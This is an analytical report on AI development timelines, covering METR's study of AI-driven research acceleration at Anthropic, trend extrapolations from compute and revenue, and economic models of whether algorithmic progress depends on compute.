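The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Since August, the project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Its forecasts before August were less clear on this point, so they aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

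METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the revision more than any other single factor. The study drew on the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance.

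METR's estimate matters because it measures AI's effect on progress more directly than a survey of engineers does. To convert coding uplift into faster progress, the model needs estimates of how much of research is coding and how much speeding up coding helps when experiments still take time and compute. METR instead compared the overall rate of improvement with the earlier rate and estimated AI's share of the difference. This avoids some of the model's assumptions, but the estimate of AI's share is also an uncertain judgement.

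Neither compute nor revenue was the main reason for the revision. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. The project's model still uses compute to predict future progress, so it still matters for the forecast.

Revenue growth gave Lifland and colleagues little reason to change their dates. Between April and October, Anthropic's revenue run rate grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year, in the middle of the range the project had assumed in August. They say that many factors influenced them, so revenue may still have played a small part.

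The project's revenue fit is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. If 15 points still brought a tenfold increase in revenue, and the earlier rate was 15 points a year, revenue would now be growing almost 80-fold a year. The mismatch may arise because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released and therefore can't sell. The capability scores may also overstate how much more useful the models have become.

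In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. If coding uplift were really 12, Kokotajlo's other August estimates would put the Automated Coder four months away. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

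A forecaster can use the polls but discount them. In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 when the latest Anthropic survey gave 4. Measured above the no-AI baseline of 1, his estimate of the gain was a third of what staff reported. Applying the same discount to the October figure gives an uplift of about 4.7 and a wait of 12 months, which puts the Automated Coder in October 2027, seven months earlier than the same method gave in August.

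### Doubts about 2027

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but thinks the project went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. If nobody slowed AI development and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a great deal.

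He also thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold about six weeks before METR's report, whereas Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3-fold for the year. A forecaster who believed Anthropic's estimate would have had less to revise in November. The forecasters had a reason to wait for METR, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its progress look fast. But METR relied on Anthropic's data, and outsiders can't check the evidence that the company redacted.

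Much of the case for a sustained acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the results from internal models rule out a single jump in capabilities, but he observes that on public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate. If a milestone were 24 months away at the old rate, a single jump worth six months of progress would reduce the wait to 18 months, while a lasting doubling of the rate would reduce it to 12.

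In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes the evidence from time horizons by comparing forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there than METR's tests suggest. The length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend had predicted. He attributes the gap to the tests favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier.

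Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction, reporting that AI can complete very large software tasks when the results are easy and cheap to check. METR accepts that Anthropic's index has the same limitation and may overstate the improvement. An AI that does well on such tasks could therefore leave researchers most of the work of choosing problems and judging unclear results, which an SAR would have to take over. Naam's figures are a strong reason to give the time-horizon method less weight, but they are weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and Naam uses little, if any, Anthropic data.

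## What date each trend gives

The formula for the wait gives dates from the end of 2027 to 2040 when applied to the latest figures for compute, algorithms and revenue. These dates are this report's own calculations from published figures, not forecasts by the people or companies that supplied the figures. They assume that growth continues at a constant rate unless a slowdown or speed-up is mentioned.

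### Compute and algorithms

Suppose AGI takes a million times the effective compute of the largest training run of 2026, or six orders of magnitude more. This gap is illustrative, and no measurement shows that six orders of magnitude is a better estimate than four or eight.

The calculation below starts with compute alone and then includes three of the measured rates of algorithmic progress:

- compute alone, 5-fold a year: 6 / log(5) = 6 / 0.699 = 8.6 years
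- with algorithms improving 3-fold: 6 / log(15) = 6 / 1.176 = 5.1 years
- with algorithms improving 6-fold: 6 / log(30) = 6 / 1.477 = 4.1 years
- with algorithms improving 16-fold: 6 / log(80) = 6 / 1.903 = 3.2 years

If these waits start at the end of 2026, they end in mid-2035, early 2032, early 2031 and early 2030. The 2030 date is probably too early for the first AGI even if the gap is right, because the 16-fold rate measures how fast developers catch up with existing models.

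The forecast date depends more on whether algorithmic progress is included at all than on which measured rate is used. Including threefold progress moves the date 3.5 years earlier, and raising the rate from threefold to 16-fold moves it only another two years.

That changes if the forecaster takes the threshold from an older estimate such as Cotra's, which assumes 2020 methods. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, a millionfold gap today puts the threshold at about 2 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, between her medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. If the forecaster keeps that threshold but decides that efficiency has been improving sixfold a year, future progress is faster and more progress has already been made since 2020. The remaining gap shrinks from a million to about 16,000, and the wait falls to 2.8 years. At 16-fold, the gap is only about 43 and the wait is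 less than a year. The choice between threefold and 16-fold moves the date by more than four years.

### Nvidia's revenue

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $463 billion. The wait for $20 trillion, the threshold that Erdil derives from the wages of remote workers, is then:

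log(20,000 / 463) / log(2.03) = 1.635 / 0.307 = 5.3 years

That puts the automation of all remote work in early 2032. Leaving out the chips Nvidia sells for games and other uses hardly changes the date, because its data-centre business alone took in $107.6 billion and grew by 110 per cent, which gives 5.2 years.

A year ago, the same calculation would have given early 2035, three years later than it gives now. Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue was then $57.0 billion, growing at 62 per cent a year, which implies a wait of 9.3 years. The date has moved mostly because growth sped up. With today's revenue but last year's growth rate, it would still be the second half of 2034.

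Nvidia's outlook would give a later date still. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That is 12 per cent more than in the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2034. This guidance is weak evidence of a slowdown because companies often give cautious guidance, but it shows how much a single quarter can change a projected date five or more years away.

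Now suppose that growth does slow, with the growth rate falling by 30 per cent each time revenue doubles, as Erdil expects. Reaching $20 trillion takes 5.43 doublings. At the present rate the first takes 0.98 years, and each one after that takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before:

0.98 + 1.40 + 2.00 + 2.85 + 4.08 + (0.43 × 5.82) = 13.8 years

The date moves from early 2032 to the second half of 2040, still several years before Erdil's own median of about 2045. He made his forecast in April 2025, and Nvidia's sales have since grown severalfold without the slowdown he expected.

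### The revenue of AI companies

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026. The two thresholds used here are $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the upper part of Larsen's range. His lowest threshold, $100 billion, is now too close to be of much use in a forecast. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic would pass it in early December 2026. For $10 trillion at the same growth rate, the wait is:

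log(10,000 / 81) / log(10) = 2.09 years

The wait is 2.7 years at sixfold growth and 4.4 years at threefold growth. A threefold rate would make sense if revenue rose only as fast as Anthropic's computing capacity, which one person replying to Larsen expected to roughly triple in the following year.

Choosing among these rates is difficult because Anthropic's growth depends so much on the period over which it is measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic's potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available* puts the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July and about $71 billion at the end of September. With earlier figures of about $9 billion for the end of 2025 and $30 billion for April, this gives four quite different growth rates:

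| Period ending 31 October 2026 | Growth in the period | Equivalent yearly growth | Date of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 9-fold | 14-fold | August 2028 |
| Just under seven months | 2.7-fold | About 6-fold | July 2029 |
| Three months | 1.25-fold | 2.4-fold | April 2032 |
| One month | 1.14-fold | 4.9-fold | November 2029 |

Booked revenue is just as erratic. It rose by 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. At that rate, revenue would grow 29-fold in a year, compared with 4.6-fold at the third quarter's rate. The seven-month period is a reasonable compromise because it smooths out single good months and leaves out most of the exceptional first quarter.

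Stock analysts expect slower growth than any of these figures. According to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, their consensus is that Anthropic's revenue will be $54.6 billion in 2026 and $126.9 billion in 2027. Part of that 2.3-fold growth has already happened, because by October revenue was running at $81 billion a year. If the 2027 total is close to the annual rate in the middle of that year, the consensus implies that revenue will roughly double each year from now on and take about seven years to reach $10 trillion. Even the highest of the 13 estimates, $153.9 billion, implies growth of about 2.6-fold a year, which would take five years to reach $10 trillion.

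Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed people who put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives a combined run rate of about $131 billion for the end of October, compared with $30 billion at the start of the year. That is 5.9-fold growth a year, and the wait for Erdil's $20 trillion is:

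log(20,000 / 131) / log(5.9) = 2.8 years

This date is also sensitive to growth in recent months. Growth from You and Bye's August figure of $105 billion to the end of October was equivalent to 2.4- to 3.8-fold a year, depending on which day in August their figure refers to. At those rates, the two companies would reach $20 trillion between mid-2030 and mid-2032.

### The dates side by side

| Trend | Start value | Growth per year | Threshold | Date | Milestone |
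|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | Largest run of 2026 | 5-fold | A million times the start value (assumed) | Mid-2035 | AGI |
| Compute and algorithms | Same | 15-fold (5 × 3) | Same | Early 2032 | AGI |
| Compute and algorithms | Same | 30-fold (5 × 6) | Same | Early 2031 | AGI |
| Compute and algorithms | Same | 80-fold (5 × 16) | Same | Early 2030 | AGI |
| Nvidia's revenue | $463 billion | 2.03-fold | $20 trillion | Early 2032 | All remote work |
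| Nvidia's revenue, slowing | $463 billion | 2.03-fold at first, with the growth rate falling 30% per doubling | $20 trillion | Second half of 2040 | All remote work |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $131 billion | 5.9-fold | $20 trillion | September 2029 | All remote work |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 10-fold | $1 trillion or $10 trillion | December 2027 or December 2028 | AI research would slow more without AI than without people |
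| Anthropic | $81 billion | 6-fold | $1 trillion or $10 trillion | March 2028 or July 2029 | Same |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 3-fold | $1 trillion or $10 trillion | February 2029 or March 2031 | Same |

Several of the dates fall between 2029 and 2032, but their agreement is not evidence for those years. The compute dates depend on the assumed gap. For example, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would move the second row from early 2032 to late 2033. The Anthropic rows are for an easier milestone.

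Only the revenue rows for Nvidia and for the two AI companies combined have the same milestone and threshold. With constant growth, their dates are more than two years apart. Both trends could continue until 2029 only if AI companies earned far more for each dollar spent on chips. In September 2029, the two companies' revenue would be $20 trillion and Nvidia's about $3.5 trillion, so the ratio between them would have risen about twentyfold, from about 0.28 now to 5.8. The ratio could rise because AI companies also use chips from other suppliers and could raise prices or use a larger share of their chips to serve customers. But a twentyfold rise in under three years is a lot to expect, which is a reason to doubt the earlier date.

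### What an uncertain threshold costs

If a forecaster knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between a low and a high value, the uncertainty in the date is the wait for the high value minus the wait for the low one. The present value cancels out:

years of uncertainty = log(high / low) / log(yearly growth factor)

More accurate data on current revenue or compute therefore can't reduce this uncertainty. The same spread in the threshold costs more years when growth is slower:

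| Growth per year | Tenfold spread | Hundredfold spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2.03-fold (Nvidia) | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 15-fold (compute and algorithms) | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

Revenue thresholds are much less uncertain than compute thresholds, but the dates they give can be about as uncertain. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which is 4.3 years of growth if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Larsen's revenue thresholds span a factor of 100, which is 4.2 years of growth if Anthropic's revenue grows threefold a year. Revenue gives a noticeably narrower range of dates only while it grows faster than that.

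Errors in the threshold shift the date much more if growth slows. At constant growth, doubling Nvidia's threshold from $20 trillion to $40 trillion delays the date by about a year. If the growth rate falls by 30 per cent with each doubling, the delay is about seven years. The slowdown matters less at a lower threshold. Nvidia would reach $2 trillion in 2.1 years with constant growth or 2.6 years with the slowdown.

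The results of Epoch AI's 2023 model are lopsided, probably for the same reason. Its 10th percentile for transformative AI is 2025, four years before the median, while its 90th is 55 years after the median. Besides its ceiling on spending, the model limits the total improvement in algorithms, with a median limit of about five orders of magnitude. In simulations with a low threshold, effective compute reaches it before either limit has much effect, but when the threshold is high, growth may have almost stopped by then.

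### Which assumption moves each date most

For compute and algorithms, the threshold affects the date most. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates 4.3 years apart at 15-fold growth, and adding her evolution anchor widens the range to 7.7 years. Choosing between threefold and 16-fold algorithmic progress moves the date by two years if the gap is measured from today.

Feedback from AI to research could matter as much as the threshold, but only if it became very strong. If algorithms now improve sixfold a year and AI doubled the speed of that progress, they would improve 36-fold a year, and the wait for a millionfold increase would fall from 4.1 years to 2.7. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, the wait would be about eight months, and even three months at that speed would cover two of the six orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks a tenfold acceleration is unlikely,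 while the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on a strong feedback effect. Growth rates measured in 2026 may already include some help from AI, so a forecaster who adds a feedback effect to them could count that help twice.

The date implied by Nvidia's revenue depends mostly on whether growth slows. Erdil's slowdown adds 8.5 years, while a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 3.3 years if growth stays constant. Feedback from AI research would probably affect this date less directly, since better algorithms don't produce more chips. They could, however, make customers willing to pay more for each chip.

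For Anthropic, the growth rate and the threshold affect the date about equally if one accepts Larsen's full range. The growth rates measured over ten months and over three months give dates for $10 trillion that are 3.6 years apart, while the hundredfold spread in the threshold moves the date by two to 4.2 years. This balance could soon change, because even at the slow pace of the past three months Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of January 2027. If AI research still depended more on people than on AI at that point, a forecaster could discard the bottom of Larsen's range. Between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the threshold moves the date by only one to two years, so the growth rate would matter more.

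## Whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute

Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes compute. If each discovery needs a larger experiment than the last, algorithmic efficiency can grow only as fast as compute allows, and a forecaster who extends both trends is partly counting compute twice. But if more research effort can make up for a shortage of experiments, algorithms could keep improving after compute stopped growing, and AI that does research could make them improve much faster.

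The two views give the same date as long as compute grows steadily, but very different dates if it slows. Suppose AGI requires a millionfold increase in effective compute, which takes 5.1 years if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If companies stopped increasing their spending on training, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, through better chips. The wait would be 9.2 years if algorithms still improved threefold a year, but 20.6 years if efficiency growth slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, to 1.3-fold a year.

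### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without important innovations from that period and found that those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed for small models by less than a factor of 100 in eleven years, or a factor of less than about 1.5 a year.

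They then trained models of increasing size with the transformer and with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer's error fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to much larger models, they could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

A single discovery of this kind can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new method saves nothing at 10^17 FLOP, but the factor it saves doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 1,000 at 10^27 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year with no further discoveries, but only until compute stops growing.

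Even so, researchers don't necessarily need huge experiments to find new methods. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage with models far smaller than frontier models by measuring how quickly the error fell as the models grew. A company with a fixed amount of compute could search for better methods in the same way, though some methods that work on small models will fail on large ones.

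Erdil thinks compute also limits the discovery of better algorithms. In his view, research effort and experiments complement each other, so a much larger workforce with the same chips would soon run short of experiments to learn from.

### A forecast in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what full dependence on compute would mean for METR's time horizons. They start with two equations:

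Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

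growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factor γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

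Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share a training method. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with γ at about 0.45, so ten times more compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider the evidence from two families decisive.

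One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach 50 per cent reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a skilled person a month, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach 80 per cent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80 per cent because AI still has further to go when compute slows. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, then:

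delay = years from the slowdown to the original date × (1/f − 1)

If growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone originally due two years later is delayed by four years, and one due three and a half years later by seven. Milestones reached before 2028 aren't delayed. Whitfill and colleagues start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, so if it now doubles faster, the slowdown would delay fewer milestones.

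Diminishing returns would instead lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, as the levelling-off suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the relationship it is used to illustrate. Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic research, and they state that this rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without matching growth in hardware. The steady trends can't confirm the assumption, because time horizons would have grown just as steadily if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, with compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving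 3.5-fold, as the paper estimates, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by 28 per cent instead of 50.

An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, so human researchers make little difference. If compute was growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, the same estimates imply that research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to offset the slowdown completely. No company could hire people that fast, but one might be able to increase the number of AI researchers it runs at that rate.

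### Whether research effort can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is between zero and 1, extra labour helps only up to a limit, and if σ is 1 or higher, there is no limit.

A standard formula for research output R shows how much this matters:

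R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour, and the formula initially gives both inputs equal weight. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases but experiment compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
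| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily substitute one for the other, but hardly change the mix if it needs them in fixed proportions.

Two ways of measuring compute gave conflicting estimates of σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute between compute and researchers. When all research compute was counted, σ was about 2.6, because compute had become much cheaper and companies had bought far more of it per researcher. The estimate fell to about zero when compute was measured by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of frontier models. These experiments had become more expensive, because frontier models had grown faster than the price of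 compute had fallen, but companies hadn't replaced them with researchers to any great extent.

Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, total compute is the right measure, and a large workforce of AI researchers could greatly speed up progress on existing chips. If they must test ideas on near-frontier models, the same workforce would mostly wait for experiments to finish. The data can't settle this because they cover only four companies, all of which were quickly expanding both inputs with investors' money.

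Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Frontier training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, so companies can run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms have kept improving. According to Epoch AI's figures, each year's new chips can run only half as many frontier-sized experiments as the previous year's.

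This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but it is weaker because some efficiency gains grow with scale. Measured efficiency can keep rising for years as companies apply an old discovery to larger models, even if they are making fewer new discoveries. The number of researchers also grew during this period, which may have hidden some of the slowdown from having fewer large experiments.

Davidson also argues that a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of useful experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. Good researchers get more from each experiment because they choose better ones, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early. He thinks compute could hold back software-only acceleration in its later stages but probably wouldn't prevent it from starting.

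AI can already do some of this compute-saving work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35 per cent of those that involve launching them. Neither task requires judging which experiments are worth running, a skill that would probably save much more compute.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If the agents are worth the same in both answers, losing 30 per cent of the compute would reduce research output about as much as losing 40 per cent of the people. With σ at 1, compute then has a weight of 59 per cent in research output and labour 41 per cent. The answers are only opinions about a short period,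 but they suggest that compute is already the scarcer input at OpenAI.

### When software could accelerate itself

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find better algorithms. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback loop accelerates progress even with a fixed stock of chips if the elasticities along it multiply to more than 1. If the product is below 1, AI still adds to progress, but each further doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

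Whitfill and colleagues cite figures for OpenAI that allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Labour has a weight of 0.67 in research output and λ/β is about 0.95, so a permanent 1 per cent increase in labour eventually raises efficiency by about 0.64 per cent (0.67 × 0.95). If doubling efficiency only lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, the loop's strength is also about 0.64, which is too weak for software-only acceleration.

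Better algorithms would almost certainly also make each AI researcher more capable, and that could still make the loop strong enough. To reach a strength of 1, doubling efficiency would have to help research as much as tripling the number of researchers, or as much as a sixfold increase if labour has the lower weight that OpenAI's survey implies. Nobody has measured this effect well, so the estimate doesn't rule software-only acceleration in or out.

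The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that σ is 1. As long as people still do some essential work, additional AI researchers help less. If σ is below 1, the loop weakens as AI labour becomes abundant, so an acceleration could begin and then fade. A software loop too weak to sustain an acceleration alone could still contribute to one that also involves hardware, because better AI brings in money to pay for more compute.

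### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which was a major reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

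Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

For its main measurement, METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

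METR's overall estimate is that progress is twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but this applies only to well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing, so the study doesn't show progress without more compute. Chan and Huamani blur the difference between growth and faster growth in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* when they write that METR ruled out the growth of computing power as the cause. METR's finding also doesn't cover experiment compute, whose growth could have sped up.

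The result is still hard to reconcile with full dependence on compute. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress relies on growing compute and other inputs bring diminishing returns. The following estimates use the model of Whitfill and colleagues with λ/β at 0.95, and assume that AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon and that training and experiment compute both used to grow fivefold a year. Without faster growth in training compute, a 1.9-fold acceleration would require experiment compute to grow nearly a hundredfold a year. Even a 1.5-fold acceleration, the low end of METR's interval, would require it to grow 26-fold a year. It is much more likely that additional research labour, mostly from AI, contributed to the acceleration.

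A rough estimate of the additional labour this would take assumes that compute and algorithms contributed equally to progress before October 2025, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest, and that compute's contribution hasn't changed. If the old rate of progress is set at 1, compute still adds 0.5 and algorithms now add 1.4. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, algorithms would have added 0.68 without it, so AI has about doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. With experiment compute growing as before, that doubling requires about three times as much research labour if labour's weight is 0.67, and about six times if it is 0.41.

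These figures are plausible but hard to reach. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they now work, in meetings as well as coding. It considers this very unlikely. By October, though, staff were using stronger models and reporting much larger gains, so a real threefold gain is easier to believe.

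### Doubts about the acceleration

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

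Besides AECI's focus on easily checked tasks, METR warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

Much of the change may instead have been a single jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than 1.9 times. dprkay expected some speed-up after Mythos because Anthropic could then use the model in its own research.

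The jump seen with Mythos could have come from compute, because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written before METR's study, guesses that training it took about 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly on the long-term trend for frontier models but may be above Anthropic's own, in which case progress would slow again once Anthropic's compute returned to trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain Mythos. But METR saw Anthropic's compute records and rejected faster growth in training compute as the explanation, which is a strong reason to discount the compute objection.

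METR says in its report that it saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see how METR judged whether experiment compute was holding research back.

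Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

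Those reasons are understandable, but Anthropic's earlier public account was less alarming than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

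The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

This evidence fits partial dependence on compute better than full dependence or none. Gains that grow with scale would fade if compute stopped growing, but METR's study suggests that research labour can speed up algorithmic progress without faster growth in training compute. Suppose half of the growth in efficiency depends on growth in compute and the rest would continue without it. If spending on training stopped growing, the millionfold increase in effective compute would then take 12.7 years. A forecaster who expects AI to do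 more of the research would forecast a shorter time, but no published measurement shows how much shorter.

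## How long each trend can keep growing

Much of the recent growth in AI computing came from AI taking a larger share of existing chip production, and from the leading companies taking a larger share of AI chips. Neither share can exceed 100 per cent, and once they stop rising, the leading companies' compute can grow only as fast as the world makes more chips and builds data centres to run them.

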